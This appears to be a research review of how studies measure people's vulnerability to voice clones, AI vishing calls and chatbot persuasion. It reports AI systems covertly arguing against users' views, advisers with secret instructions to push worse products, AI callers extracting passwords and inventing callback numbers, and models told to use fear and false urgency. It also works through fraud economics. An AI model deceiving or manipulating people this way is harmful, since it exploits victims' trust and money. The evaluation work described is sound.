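The same technology therefore succeeded about 80% of the time in one task and 39% in the other. The tasks differed in more than their wording, since the people comparing speakers also had a second clip for reference and weren't warned about AI. But the comparison suggests that a "real or AI" test can badly understate how often a clone would pass as a particular person. The clerk is more likely to wonder whether the caller is his boss than whether the caller is a machine, and once he decides it is his boss, he may never consider that it could be a machine.

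With longer clips, people judging whether a voice was real were more accurate, while people comparing speakers answered "same" more often. Barrington and colleagues suggest that a suspicious listener should ask open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. That is reasonable advice for someone who already suspects a clone, but a longer conversation might reassure someone who is only wondering whether the caller is really the director.

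The speakers in these tests were strangers to the participants, who compared two clips played one after the other. The clerk has to compare the caller with his memory of the director's voice, which is less exact than a recording he has just heard, so a poorer clone might fool him. But he also knows the director's favourite phrases and usual greeting, which might help him notice a fake. The German experiment with a professor's cloned voice gives only mixed evidence on which effect matters more, because familiarity seemed to help his students but not his colleagues.

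### Trust cues when people are already listening for fakes

Erscoi and Kinnunen varied three cues that might make a listener more trusting. They told some of their 47 participants that the clips came from a promising new communication technology, and others that a malicious group was targeting the platform's users. Before each clip, participants saw a pleasant or an unpleasant picture, depending on their group. The researchers also labelled about half the clips, chosen at random, as coming from a verified source, regardless of whether the voice was genuine.

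None of the cues had a significant main effect on detection, but the published standard errors indicate how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Listeners marked 19.4% of the synthetic speech as fake overall, and the figures are changes in that share.

| Change in cue | Change in synthetic speech marked (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about attackers instead of praise for the technology | −1.9 | −11 to +8 |
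| Unpleasant instead of pleasant pictures | +4.0 | −5 to +13 |
| No "verified source" label | +3.1 | −1 to +7 |

The result rules out very large effects, but not smaller ones that would still matter in practice. If the true effect were at the far end of its interval, the label would have stopped listeners from marking about a third of the synthetic speech they would otherwise have caught. Detection also had little room to fall on the fully synthetic clips, where listeners marked only 8.3% of the speech even with all the time they wanted.

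Unlimited time could also have hidden an effect. On average, participants spent 32 seconds less on labelled clips than on unlabelled ones, as one would expect if a trusted source made people scrutinise less. But they could replay a clip until they were satisfied, so making less effort may not have made them less accurate. Scrutinising less is more likely to cause errors when someone hears a call only once and has little time to decide.

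The detection task is probably the most important limit, because it had participants looking for fakes whatever the label or their mood. The nurses on the telephone had not been told to look for anything, and most never asked who was calling. Erscoi and Kinnunen's null result is fair evidence that a reassuring label doesn't greatly change what people hear when they are already looking for a fake, but it can't show whether rank or haste would keep the clerk from looking at all. The label was also a weak substitute for a superior, since it carried no orders and participants could ignore it without angering anyone.

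Listeners also seem to have noticed more than they reported. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the quality of fully synthetic clips more than a point lower than that of genuine ones, yet they left most of the synthetic speech unmarked. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that an attacker could get people to comply if they sense something is wrong but don't act on it. About half of the nurses who complied in Hofling's study had similarly seen from the label that the dose was double the maximum, and went to give it anyway.

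## Whether the target suspects anything and can check

Researchers running a detection study tell volunteers that some of the voices are fake. In most studies about half the clips are fake, a far higher share than anyone hears in daily life. *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2024) lists four earlier experiments on cloned speech, and in all four the participants knew about the fakes beforehand.

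The announcement makes people look for fakes, which the accounts clerk may never think of doing. The high share of fakes also makes "fake" a sensible answer whenever they are in doubt, whereas the clerk would offend many real callers if he answered that way. Both conditions probably make people look harder to deceive than they are. But participants in these studies can't put the phone down and check, as the clerk can.

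### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people normally don't ask whether a message is honest. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) summarises his truth-default theory as the claim that people assume information is authentic until something gives them enough reason for suspicion. That could be a story that contradicts known facts, an obvious motive to lie, or a warning from someone else. Levine also holds that people catch lies more reliably through outside evidence or a later confession than by watching how someone speaks. He considers the default reasonable because most messages are honest, so people who believe almost all of them are rarely wrong.

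The best-known figures on lie detection come from a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people judging truths and lies without special aids or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, believing 61% of the truths and spotting 47% of the lies. This gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about −0.18, a modest lean towards belief.

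Ivory and colleagues found almost the same sensitivity for cloned voices. Their 172 participants heard 40 clips once each, half of them ElevenLabs clones, and were right 54% of the time, with a d′ of 0.20. The match with lie detection is probably a coincidence, since sensitivity to clones depends on which clones are used. The bias towards answering "real" was smaller, at −0.07. Ivory and colleagues argue that it would be larger in daily life, because they had told participants to expect synthetic voices, and on Levine's theory this warning should have switched off the truth-default. This is plausible, but they had no unwarned group for comparison.

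### People who have not been warned

An unprimed target is a participant who doesn't know that deception may occur. Malinka and colleagues created this condition by telling 31 people, most of them in their early twenties, that they were testing the usability of voice messages. Each person played a game over WhatsApp in which a narrator sent five voice messages, each with two true statements and one false one about a country. One of the five messages used a clone of the narrator's voice, made with the 2022 system YourTTS. Twelve specialists rated the clone's quality as only fair, and in a later test by the same research group, ordinary listeners easily caught YourTTS fakes.

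The instructions asked players to report anything unusual, but nobody reacted to the clone during the game. One player asked to hear the message again but then answered the question. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people said the sound had been poorer and one mentioned a sign of a deepfake. When the researchers then revealed that one or more of the messages had been fake, 26 of the 31 picked only the clone.

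Poor hearing can't explain the rise from one person to 26, because the same people were judging the same recording. Many of them had noticed a flaw and given it an innocent explanation. About a third said they had expected some loss of quality and had never considered that a recording might be fraudulent. But the 84% success rate once they knew overstates what a merely suspicious person could do. They could compare five messages, and more than half said they had picked the clone because it sounded different from the rest, whereas the clerk has one call and nothing to compare it with.

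Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, ran a larger test with video. They showed UK adults a genuine interview with the actor Tom Cruise, then five more clips of him. One group of 361 saw only genuine clips, while another group of 354 saw a well-made deepfake among the five. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes. The standard error of the difference was 3.5 points, so the deepfake could have raised reports by about five points at most.

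In both groups, the clip people most often called odd was genuine. People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 points more likely to report something odd, but the presence of a deepfake did not significantly change how often they did so. Knowing about deepfakes had apparently made them readier to doubt any clip.

In another study, *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), viewers watched short clips and answered other questions about them before being asked whether the person in each one was real. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, report that these viewers were right 51% of the time, while people who knew they were looking for deepfakes in the same collection did significantly better than chance. Some clips in that collection are much harder to judge than others, so part of the gap may come from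 which clips each study used.

### What a warning adds

Lewis and colleagues told a third group (365 people) that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and no other clip, and 45% chose more than one clip. Requiring a fully correct answer is harsh, because someone who judges single clips correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 12% of the time. Among those who chose a single clip, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing, so the warned group could see or hear some difference.

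It is less clear whether the warning itself helped, because the warned group had to say which clips were fake, while the others only had to say whether anything seemed odd. The words "at least one" also encouraged people to choose several. Lewis and colleagues take the many wrong choices as a hint that warnings make people doubt genuine videos too. They cite a firmer result from Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), who found that a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve the accompanying video, whether it was real or fake. In signal-detection terms, such a warning shifts the criterion for calling a video fake without changing sensitivity.

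*Unmasking Illusions* (2024) tested how well warned and unwarned people could spot audiovisual deepfakes. The groups were about equally accurate, though the warned group seemed more confident. Overall, participants rated their confidence at 78% and were right 66% of the time. An extra warning may add little once people have to rate videos as real or fake, because they already know from the question what to look for. The result doesn't conflict with the WhatsApp game, in which players hadn't yet been asked that question.

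### When fakes are rare

Suspicion also has a price, which depends on the base rate. Lewis and colleagues give the formula for the share of a person's alarms that are true:

share of true alarms = Dp / [Dp + A(1 − p)]

D is the share of fakes that the person flags, A is the share of genuine items flagged by mistake and p is the base rate.

A listener who flags 90% of clones and 10% of genuine callers has a d′ of about 2.6, well above that of most groups in these experiments. If one call in a thousand is fake, 10,000 calls include 10 clones and 9,990 genuine callers. She flags 9 of the clones and 999 of the genuine callers, so fewer than 1% of her alarms are correct. In a laboratory where half the calls are fake, the same ability would make 90% of her alarms correct.

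She could raise fewer false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before she flags a call. But if one call in a thousand is fake, she would have to miss about six in seven clones for half of her alarms to be correct. The truth default therefore looks more like a reasonable response to a world with few fakes than a weakness. The clerk can do better by being suspicious only where fakes are common. If one in twenty calls asking him to pay a new account is fraudulent (another invented figure), nearly a third of the careful listener's alarms about such calls would be correct.

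People seem to adjust to how rare fakes are, even when their job is to catch every one. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy declined logarithmically, falling by about the same amount each time the attack rate dropped by a given factor. At 1%, each person saw only about three attacks, so the estimate for any one person is rough. Sawyer and Hancock conclude that the more attacks a filter removes, the more likely people are to miss the ones that get past it.

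*You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, suggests that much of this effect comes from a shift in people's criterion. People made more errors on the mismatches when a fifth of the cards didn't match the person, and more on the matches when a fifth did. A general loss of ability would have produced more errors of both kinds.

Groh and colleagues found no such effect in an experiment where people judged 20 political speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Either 20% or 80% of the speeches were fabricated, and the rate made no significant difference to how well people told real from fabricated. But participants didn't know the rate and got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn it over 20 speeches. The lower rate, 20%, was also the highest rate in the email experiment. The result is good evidence that moderate changes in the proportion of fakes don't matter much in a short test,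 but it provides little evidence about what happens when one item in a hundred is fake.

Long exposure may matter as well as rarity. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% to 60.9% as people judged more items. The clerk answers the phone all day, but few voice experiments last long enough to reveal a similar decline.

### Automated phone calls with four levels of warning

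The most direct evidence on warnings comes from live phone calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI could use vishing, or phishing by phone, to get people to give away confidential information. They recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of an invented company. Each person took three calls, one of them malicious. In that call the AI posed as a business partner or a colleague and asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number.

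Nobody knew that the callers were machines. The study ran in four waves of 60 people, and each wave heard more than the last about the danger of giving out information.

| What the wave heard beforehand | Disclosed | Refused | Deferred or began a callback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
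| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 | 25 | 11 | 1 |
| The company has already suffered attacks by phone | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

("Other" covers technical faults and people who gave wrong information.)

Disclosure fell from 77% in the first wave to 33% in the last. The general reminder mostly led people to defer, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Outright refusals rose only when people had examples of what to protect. Also telling people about earlier attacks seems to have added little, although with 60 people per wave, a difference of three people could easily be chance. The waves ran one after another, and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random, so some of the differences could come from who signed up when.

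After the calls, the researchers revealed that the callers had been AI and asked participants when they had realised it. About 82% said at once or after a few exchanges. Some of that is probably hindsight, but if the answers are taken at face value, about 197 people noticed they were talking to a machine. Since 124 people disclosed something, at least 81 must have done both, or about two thirds of everyone who disclosed.

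Recognising that the caller was a machine evidently didn't make these people suspect fraud. Companies do use automated callers, and a secretary's job is to help whoever rings. People who found the voice more realistic disclosed more often, but the correlation was weak (0.20). An evaluator who measured only whether people could tell the caller was an AI would have concluded that the system was mostly harmless.

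All the data, including the password and social security number, were invented, so participants lost nothing by reading them out, which may have raised disclosure. The mix of calls probably lowered it, because one call in three was malicious, far more than a real secretary receives. Figueiredo and colleagues say that their results don't carry over directly to real victims. The differences between waves are more useful than any single percentage. Replacing the invented secrets with real ones would be restricted by the limits on undisclosed experiments.

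### Growing distrust of genuine voices

If people hear more about voice cloning every year, they may be changing their criterion without any warning from a researcher. Müller and Choong's listening game, run from the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, allows a rough comparison over time because it repeats the game in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021). About half the clips were fake in both games.

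The 472 players of the earlier game spotted 72.9% of the fakes, and the 1,768 players of the new one spotted 71.2%. Recognition of genuine voices fell much further, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech, rather than become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

Calculating d′ and c leads to a different interpretation. The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if only d′ or only c had changed.

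| Case | Genuine voices accepted | Fakes spotted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 64.1% | 71.2% | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| Only the criterion changes | 69% | 76% | 1.21 | +0.10 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 68% | 68% | 0.92 | 0.00 |

If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 76% of the fakes, more than before. They caught slightly fewer, so their sensitivity must have fallen too, and the extra suspicion offset most of the resulting drop in fakes caught. The lower sensitivity accounts for more of the 8.6-point fall in recognition of genuine voices than the change in criterion does. The shift towards suspicion is also small compared with the shift of about 0.58 towards acceptance that restaurant noise produced in 2021.

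The two games differ in ways that could produce some of this. The genuine clips came from different collections, and if the newer ones sounded odder, players would have rejected more of them without being more distrustful in general. Players also improved with practice, and those in the first game averaged about 32 rounds, compared with 20 in the second. The baseline is uncertain too. Müller and colleagues reported human accuracy as 80%, but the later paper gives 72.8% for the same players, perhaps because one figure averages over types of fake and the other over rounds.

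All these players were looking for fakes, so the comparison can't show whether people have become more suspicious of ordinary phone calls. But if the criterion is drifting, an evaluator who reuses last year's acceptance rates will misjudge this year's risk, even for an unchanged voice clone. Evaluators could detect the drift by including genuine recordings in every test.

### Ringing back and other checks

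Participants in a detection study have to decide from the clip alone whether it is fake. A clerk who doubts a request from the finance director can ring the director on the number in the company directory, and if the director answers, the quality of the clone no longer matters. When an experiment on nurses was repeated with colleagues available to consult, most of the nurses refused to give an overdose, although the repeat also changed two other details. A test that forbids checking may therefore overstate how often a fake would succeed.

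How much it overstates depends on how often people check, and there are few figures on this. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants chose whether to bin an email, keep it or look for more information. They looked for more information on 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones, and kept 26% of the phishing emails. In Figueiredo and colleagues' phone study, 48 of 240 secretaries (20%) deferred the request or began a callback. That is more encouraging, but 42 of those 48 had heard at least a general reminder to be careful.

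A target who checks can still be deceived if the attacker controls the means of checking. Malinka and colleagues describe a fraud in Hong Kong in which a finance worker received an unusual message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The worker was suspicious at first but was reassured by a video call with what looked and sounded like several colleagues. The attackers controlled the call, and the company lost $25 million. Similarly, when one of the secretaries asked the AI caller for a number, it made one up, and ringing a number that the caller supplies does not verify who the caller is.

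The clerk can also test a caller during the call. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) studied requests that are easy for a person but hard for software that converts one voice into another as someone speaks, such as whispering or speaking over music. Listeners judged ordinary speech correctly only 52% of the time, but were right 89% of the time when the speaker had to talk over instrumental music. Some requests helped much less, such as asking for foreign words (59%). Accuracy averaged 72.6% across ordinary speech and ten such requests.

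The researchers then added a detector. Participants made a judgement, saw the detector's verdict and could change their minds, which raised accuracy from 72.6% to 79.4%. Accuracy reached 84.5% only when the detector's verdict replaced participants' judgements whenever the detector's confidence was higher than theirs, which happened in 44% of decisions. The detector alone scored 87.7%. Part of the gain from 72.6% to 84.5% therefore came from taking decisions away from people.

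When people had made a mistake and the machine's advice was right, they corrected themselves 45.4% of the time. When they had been right and the advice was wrong, it misled them 29.8% of the time. Mittal and colleagues still see a case for combining human and machine judgements, because people and machines tended to struggle with different recordings. Sun and colleagues describe another study with a similar finding, in which people recognised genuine voices more often than several detectors did.

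Half the clips in these tests were fake, so the detector's accuracy, like a listener's, makes it look more reliable than it would be where fakes are rare. If one call in a thousand is fake and the detector errs equally often on genuine and fake calls, it would raise about 140 false alarms for every correct one. It would be more useful for deciding which calls to verify than which to reject.

An evaluator can't just subtract the people who would have checked, because the clone might not have deceived them in the first place. Suppose a voice clone deceives half of the participants in a test without callbacks, and 40% of people would call back if they could. If those 40% would all have doubted the voice, the success rate remains 50%. If they would all have been deceived, it falls to 10%. If people who doubt the voice and people who believe it are equally likely to call back, it falls to 30%.

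The little evidence there is favours the middle figure. People looked for more information about genuine emails nearly as often as about phishing, and in Ivory and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had judged a voice correctly. Someone who rings back only when unsure would therefore miss many fraudulent calls. An evaluator could measure the overlap directly by including a working number for the finance director in the participants' instructions and counting how many call it.

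## Whether the target engages and acts

Many targets let the phone ring, delete the text or close the chat window after one reply. Others listen to the end and agree with everything, but then do nothing. Participants in persuasion studies are paid to read to the end, and most of these studies then record only what participants think, not what they do. Paying people to read makes AI look more influential than it would be outside the study, and measuring opinions instead of actions can overstate or understate its influence.

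### Receiving a message and accepting it

The two-step account of receiving and accepting a message comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who set it out in 1992. It implies that

effect on the population = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

In a hypothetical example, a conversation with a chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points, and an advert raises it by 0.5 points. If 1% of voters have the conversation, support across the electorate rises by 0.1 points. If 60% see the advert, support rises by 0.3 points, three times as much, despite the advert's smaller effect on each person.

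Real campaigns may well look like this. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average.

The second term in the formula is also easy to get wrong. It refers to the people who would actually receive the message, paying as much attention as they normally would, rather than to paid participants. The people most likely to discuss an election with a chatbot are probably those most engaged in politics, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Multiplying a laboratory effect by a realistic exposure rate may therefore still overestimate the real effect.

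### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues applied the model to chatbots, first testing acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The second experiment compared a newer language model with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Neither had a consistent advantage, although the adverts did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement.

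They then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. Adverts on Meta's platforms costing about $200 produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. A second campaign offered $1 for a chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had the full 5-point effect, support among everyone who saw the offer would rise by about 0.04 points.

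A conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on the recruitment method. Dividing by 0.05 gives $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded. Chen and colleagues estimated $100 for adverts. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same range from the published version, $48 to $75.

The chatbot's apparent advantage comes from unequal assumptions about how much of a survey effect would survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this for an advert. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, and assumes that the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and their transcripts suggested that survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through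 Meta. Applying the same percentage to both gives a very different comparison.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advert, cost per voter | Chatbot, cost per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 60% (the highest expert estimate) | $1.70 | $80–120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

The published comparison uses the highest figure for adverts and the lowest for chatbots. At these prices, a chatbot is cheaper only if the share of its survey effect that it keeps is at least 48 times the share an advert keeps. It might keep a somewhat larger share, since someone who types a reply is paying attention and someone waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But if adverts keep 14%, a chatbot can't keep 48 times as much, because that would be more than 100%.

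Newer models are more persuasive once people engage with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two more survey experiments, with 19,145 people. On immigration, four models from 2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert from the earlier study. Longer replies may explain some of the improvement, because the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words in these conversations and 281 in the earlier comparison with adverts. An effect one and a half or two times as large still does little to close the 48-fold gap in cost.

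### Eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use

Velez and colleagues measured both steps in the same people in a field experiment. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. For part of the sample, the assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinion about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

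Opportunities to deliver the message were rare, even though the researchers had picked a subject that touches on jobs and money and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the treatment group. The researchers then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end, leaving 40% who never encountered the message.

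Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. People in the treatment group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for people who received the message because of the treatment, compared with 0.36 in the open conversation. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on people who received the message accounts for a factor of about five.

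Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is hard. The field result fits this if "attention" means more than having the words on the screen. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared while the user was asking about something else. Timing also matters, because the survey measured opinion minutes after the open conversation, whereas the covert mentions could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening in the day before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14. That comparison is less reliable, because the researchers chose it afterwards and people's own behaviour determined who was in the group.

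Repeated persuasive conversations didn't obviously persuade people more. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion there would be. The third of the treatment group with the most predicted openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

A company could push harder, though it might lose customers. Users in the treatment group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But the instruction was deliberately mild, nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. The 0.034 comes from one cautious campaign, so it shouldn't be read as an upper limit.

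### The dispute over political influence

Several writers have concluded that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that models out-argue experts in studies but finds no evidence that they are as persuasive outside them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, with or without AI. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won his Texas Senate race in the November 2026 US midterm elections.

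Election results are weak evidence of whether deepfakes change votes, since nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them. Velez and colleagues estimated that their covert campaign would shift about one vote in a hundred on a ballot proposal, with a margin of error that includes zero. An effect of that size could decide a close race, but nobody could detect it from the result.

The figures on exposure are more convincing. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of 250,000 US conversations from the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But campaigns can raise the subject themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some were experimenting before the midterms with AI that texts voters, sometimes to persuade them. Voters receive these texts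 without asking for them, but still have to read them and reply. There is therefore good reason to think that laboratory effects overstate what AI can currently do to political opinion.

### Getting a signature

People often try to change someone's opinion in order to get them to act, for example to vote or pay. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes. A control group discussed something non-political. The AI tried to get the others to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs, without revealing its aim. Signing took some effort, because participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree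 to receive emails from the organisation.

The AI raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and different prompts. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus. These are large effects for a short chat, but people lose much less by signing than by making a wrong payment. The participants were also again paid to stay in the conversation.

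The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the versions ranked in the same order on both measures, while 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

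There are too few conditions to establish that attitudes and action are unrelated. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.47 to +0.55 for the first correlation and from −0.60 to +0.79 for the second, so attitudes could predict action moderately or even fairly well. Sampling error in each condition's estimate would also pull the correlations towards zero.

Better evidence comes from a prompt to supply facts about the issue, which the researchers tested in both experiments. In the first, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of randomly chosen prompts, but the two produced nearly the same number of signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but was the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7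 points. An evaluator who chose the facts prompt because it did well on attitudes, and reported its result as the model's best, would understate the model's effect on signing by nearly a third.

Attitudes also moved mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A supporter near the top of the attitude scale has little room to become more favourable but may not have signed yet. Similarly, the accounts clerk already believes that suppliers should be paid and that the finance director can order a payment, so a caller mainly needs to get him to act.

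Even rankings of tactics by their effect on attitudes may not carry over from one model to another, so a test that uses only one tactic can understate how persuasive a model is. Chen, Kalla and Le used a facts prompt from the earlier research in which more claims meant more persuasion. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

Other experiments have also found that AI can affect people's beliefs and actions differently. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. An AI that argued for the theory raised their belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts they then wrote. An AI that argued against it had a large effect on the posts. In *What Would Jeeves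 Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) let people talk with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their own budgets. The advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of the economics stayed much the same. A test that recorded only belief would overestimate the pro-conspiracy AI's influence on what people do and underestimate the budget adviser's.

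### Why a fraudster has an easier task

The objection from low exposure is much weaker for fraud, because a fraudster may need only one payment, while a campaign needs tens of thousands of votes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster's AI rings 10,000 companies, 5% of the clerks stay on the line, and 1% of those pay. Five companies lose money, or 0.05% of those called, which is the same percentage that Chen and colleagues assumed for an advert's effect on voters. If each company loses $50,000, the fraudster makes $250,000, and his 500 conversations cost $1,840 at the highest price per conversation that Chen and colleagues estimated.

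A fraudster can also choose whom to approach. Most voters have no reason to talk to a political chatbot, but answering calls about invoices is part of a clerk's job. Self-selection during the conversation probably favours the fraudster too. Voters who engage tend to hold firm opinions, whereas clerks are more likely to keep talking to a false finance director if they believe him. For fraud, the effect on people who engage could therefore be larger than the average effect on everyone an evaluator recruits.

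Some targets are already talking to an AI and have asked for its advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, then consulted an AI and rated them again. One option was designed to be the best, but some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse one, sometimes a product that didn't exist. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. Between 79% and 87% of the people they advised on those decisions still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

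The hidden assistant in the field experiment had to wait for a relevant topic to come up, whereas these advisers had instructions to distort their answer to the question they were asked. Such questions are also more common than political ones. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 4.5% of conversations concerned everyday money and work and about 0.7% concerned the midterms, although the platform's suggestions will have raised the first figure.

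Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment had to consult the adviser, and they rated options instead of spending their own money, so the 38-point result doesn't measure how often fraud would succeed. An outsider would also need some control over the chatbot his target uses. He could run one himself or plant material in the sources that a popular one searches. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than their changed instructions did, but they didn't test this.

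## How current evaluations treat the target

AI developers test for manipulation much as academics do, by paying people online to talk with a chatbot and measuring what changes. In one of the most detailed of these tests, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India. The test covered money and health as well as politics, so it comes closer to the accounts clerk's situation than most persuasion research. But its participants had no boss on the line and no payment run to finish, and in the policy task they couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up.

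### Nine experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. Everyone then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one free and one using their own bonus money.

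The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. Under "explicit steering", it was also told to use particular manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. Under "non-explicit steering", it was not told to use these cues and was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The cards were also one-sided, so the study measured how much more the model achieved than slanted reading material would.

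In the policy task, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of £3 (or $3 or ₹180) to a campaign group. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real £1 on their chosen strategy. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, and could ask for a health adviser or trade their bonus for a few days' supply.

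When the model argued for the side a participant already favoured, the researchers counted her belief as "strengthened" if she moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. When it argued for the other side, they counted her belief as "flipped" if she crossed the midpoint. A move from 5 to 45 is therefore not counted, even though a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip.

The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. Each cell lists the cards first, then non-explicit steering, then explicit steering.

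| Outcome (%) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Belief flipped | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Committed bonus money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

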